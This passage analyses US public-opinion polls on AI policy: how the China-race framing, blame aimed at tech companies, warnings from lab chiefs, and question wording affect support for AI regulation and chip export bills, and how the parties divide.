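A 2019 report by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, includes an early experiment on the subject. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some also read a short news article. One version quoted a national security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. A third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether they agreed with spending more on military AI, and with cooperating with China even if America gave up some advantages.

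The appeals to the nation and to humanity changed little. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military spending by 27%. The experiment tested three articles on two policies, so this was one clear result out of six. It is odd that the same warning worked with one famous name but not another. Few people had thought much about AI then, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

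In more recent polls too, most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed that spring rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in late June 2026, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. That total is close to RAND's 72%, so the two polls differ mostly in how they label the answers.

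Pew also found that 54% of Republicans thought leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. RAND found that people who knew AI better cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. It concluded that the worry comes from feelings about China in general. If so, a campaign that names China will recruit many people who care about China and have no particular view on AI.

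Unlike RAND and Pew, the polling firm Change Research, which works mostly for progressive clients, asked what people would give up to lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters the firm surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if that might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them wanted the rules than opposed them. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that poll also wanted to protect America's lead and slow China down.

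In a similar Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The poll's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American leadership in technology and had no obvious reason to want that answer. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans held this view. In the same poll, 79% of adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both. However, the question about rules was about keeping them, which is easier to support than adding strict new ones, and it did not mention China.

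These answers count against the race argument because they suggest that reminding voters of China does not make most of them want weaker rules. The politicians who opposed preemption probably risked little public backlash over competition with China.

Measures aimed directly at China are popular, but voters are less united on them than Congress is. On 18 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit whose polls usually support the case for regulation, asked 1,023 likely voters about three of the chip bills. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats supported the AI Overwatch Act. The gap between the parties was 11 points on the Chip Security Act and 18 on the MATCH Act. In House committees, by contrast, the Overwatch and Chip Security bills together drew two opposing votes. An older poll by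 the institute, reported by TIME, found a 14-point gap on banning the export of powerful models to potential adversaries.

The AI Policy Institute has also polled a proposal close to the law on model weights, but only with wording that names a foreign enemy. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 71% of Republican and 65% of Democratic likely voters favoured requiring companies to adopt strong cybersecurity protections "to prevent foreign governments from obtaining access" to their technology.

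### Agreement about control, and its limits

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favoured export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries. The gap between the parties was therefore eleven points when the danger was a foreign country, compared with one point when it was AI.

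The two questions took different forms, so the results don't establish that AI is the more unifying enemy. Respondents read arguments for and against export controls, including the warning that controls could hurt American companies, but they read no argument against keeping AI under control. A fairer version of the AI question might have added that China would not wait for proof of control, and some Republicans might then have changed their answer.

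The samples are also fairly small, with 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026). Allowing for the weighting, a gap between groups of that size has a margin of error of roughly seven to nine points. The gap on export controls only just exceeds that margin, though the chip poll a week later makes it more believable. The true gap on control could be several points in either direction.

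*The AI Safety Majority* also says that export controls produced the widest gap between the parties in the study, but its own results include a wider one. When respondents had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. Voters of both parties say they want AI under control, but they disagree more when asked about a drastic way of achieving it. Signatories of open letters also disagreed more once someone drafted a bill.

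People can also agree with a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They themselves wanted to mobilise the public. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent was shown four messages at a time, 15 times, and picked the most and least compelling each time.

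Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience, but their test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also only ranks messages against each other, so a warning of extinction could persuade many people and still finish last. The ranking is still useful to a campaign that has limited money and has to choose its messages.

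A larger experiment measured how much of this willingness turns into action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most of them read a statement from a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points. About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% signed when given a link to a real one.

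### Blaming the companies

The public seems receptive to criticism of technology companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that more registered voters saw Big Tech as a threat to the country than saw big government as one. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the June poll of 1,002 voters. In Britain, *UK Compass* tested different ways of presenting AI regulation and found that only describing it as reining in "billionaire tech power" appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK.

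The closest American experiment comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group that has campaigned against preemption. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six states. They told each respondent a congressional candidate's party and one position the candidate held on AI, both chosen at random, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

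Candidates of both parties gained by supporting laws that would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and the position appealed to both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting federal preemption made little difference to Republican voters nationally, but in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, it hurt Republican candidates even among Republican voters. These results support the view that a politician can safely oppose the companies, but they don't show whether voters were motivated by hostility to companies or concern for children. A candidate who promised to make AI companies liable for damage to other businesses might gain much less. Toscano and Stone also warn that people's reports of how they would change their vote deserve some scepticism.

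Their respondents also rated quotations without knowing who had said them. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and is helping to install "a rich and powerful elite" won 44% agreement, and David Sacks's call to "help our companies win" by cutting red tape won 35%. The most popular statement, with 60%, was the Pope's, which asked the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment" and attacked nobody. It is hard to object to moral discernment, so this may be weak evidence about adversaries, but it does show that a message can be popular without one.

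In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), the Democratic data firm Blue Rose Research put the companies and foreign competition in the same question. It asked 6,594 people in March 2026 what the government's priority should be. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits. The other was to help the companies so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, and Trump voters did so by 50% to 24%.

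The comparison is loaded because anyone who chose competition also had to accept job losses, which left no suitable answer for voters who think American success in AI would create jobs. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) says the poll relied on leading questions and false choices, and calls it "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". ITIF opposes much AI regulation, but its criticism of this question is fair.

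The firm also compared more than a thousand political videos it had tested in surveys. Those that attacked corporations and billionaires over AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One example in the report claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. These results will interest Democratic campaigners more than anyone trying to win Republican votes for a bill, because a video that moves voters towards one party gives the other party a reason to resist the policy.

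### Lab chiefs as witnesses

A campaign can also present the people who run the labs as witnesses to the danger. The research firm Engagious tried this in dial tests, which are focus groups in which participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

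In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as evidence that AI could be catastrophic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and both liberals and conservatives now found the danger plausible.

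The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also small and are not selected to represent the whole public. The result is still believable, because a listener who distrusts Altman has a reason to discount his warning but doesn't need to trust him to believe in an attack that really happened. It also fits the objection that a chief executive's warning may be advertising.

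The break-in does not clearly favour one enemy, since a listener could blame either the model or the company. Participants wanted fairly specific measures afterwards. Conservatives grudgingly accepted some, such as incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, but disliked "more regulation" as a general idea. Some conservative men shared the premise of the race argument, worrying that American rules would not bind China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is close to Sanders's conclusion.

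### How the question shapes the majority

Advocates commissioned or ran many of these polls. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI, paid for another, which found guardrails more popular than staying ahead of China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). A sponsor can get a favourable result from real answers by choosing the questions and the alternatives.

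When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure. The description of the ban was the same both times, so about two-thirds of those who chose it over no regulation apparently wanted something milder and picked the ban because the milder option was missing.

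Statements that people can only accept or reject have a different weakness, since some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. The institute's highest levels of support, including 86% for a guaranteed off switch, came from such statements. In one, respondents read that there is "a serious risk of losing control" before answering whether Congress should address it. As the institute says, it paired most of its policy options with the strongest objections to them, but it did not do so for these statements.

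Its other questions are more reassuring. Across eight wordings of a question about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The majority is probably real, since it held under every wording, but its size is uncertain.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, provides an independent check because the center does not campaign on AI. The center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Eighty percent of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little." The table shows that result beside some of the others.

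| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Export controls against adversary nations (AI Policy Institute) | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, if the alternative is no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
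| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |

Most Republicans wanted more regulation when a neutral pollster asked, which supports the advocates' main claim. But the 22-point gap between the parties is far wider than the small gaps the AI Policy Institute emphasises. Part of it may reflect opinions of Trump rather than of AI, because Democrats who said the government had done too little were also criticising his administration.

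Left-right ideology seems to matter less than party. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Ideology did not predict whether someone thought AI needed regulation, but believing that AI was risky did. That estimate pools all seven countries, so it could hide a left-right divide within one of them.

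Lundgren and Tallberg also showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. In five of the countries they also preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The United States and China, the two countries that any agreement on superintelligence would need most, therefore have the publics least interested in international rules.

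### When party leaders take sides

Most of these questions did not name politicians, but in early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats said she would have, compared with 8% of Republicans. Naming two presidential rivals will split the parties on almost any subject, and this 65-point gap was the smallest of the survey's eight issues. The parties were less divided on AI than on immigration or inflation, but voters already had a party they trusted to handle it.

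Politicians can split by party before their voters do. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 and found them split by party on AI regulation (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Myrick's experiment and Yeung and Xu's suggest that voters care less about who gives a warning once both parties' leaders agree. Those leaders largely agree on China but not on regulating the labs.

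Battiston and colleagues found that a politician's statements about AI reduced polarization, because each statement most affected people who had started with the opposite view. But the politician was fictitious and had no party. A Republican voter might find the same pessimistic statement much less convincing from Bernie Sanders.

AI also ranks low among voters' concerns. Blue Rose placed it 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. People tend to hold opinions on low-priority issues loosely, so those opinions can change quickly in either direction. The Annenberg center interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer 2026. In those four months, opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Opposition grew in both parties, and no national leader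 had yet made the issue a test of loyalty.
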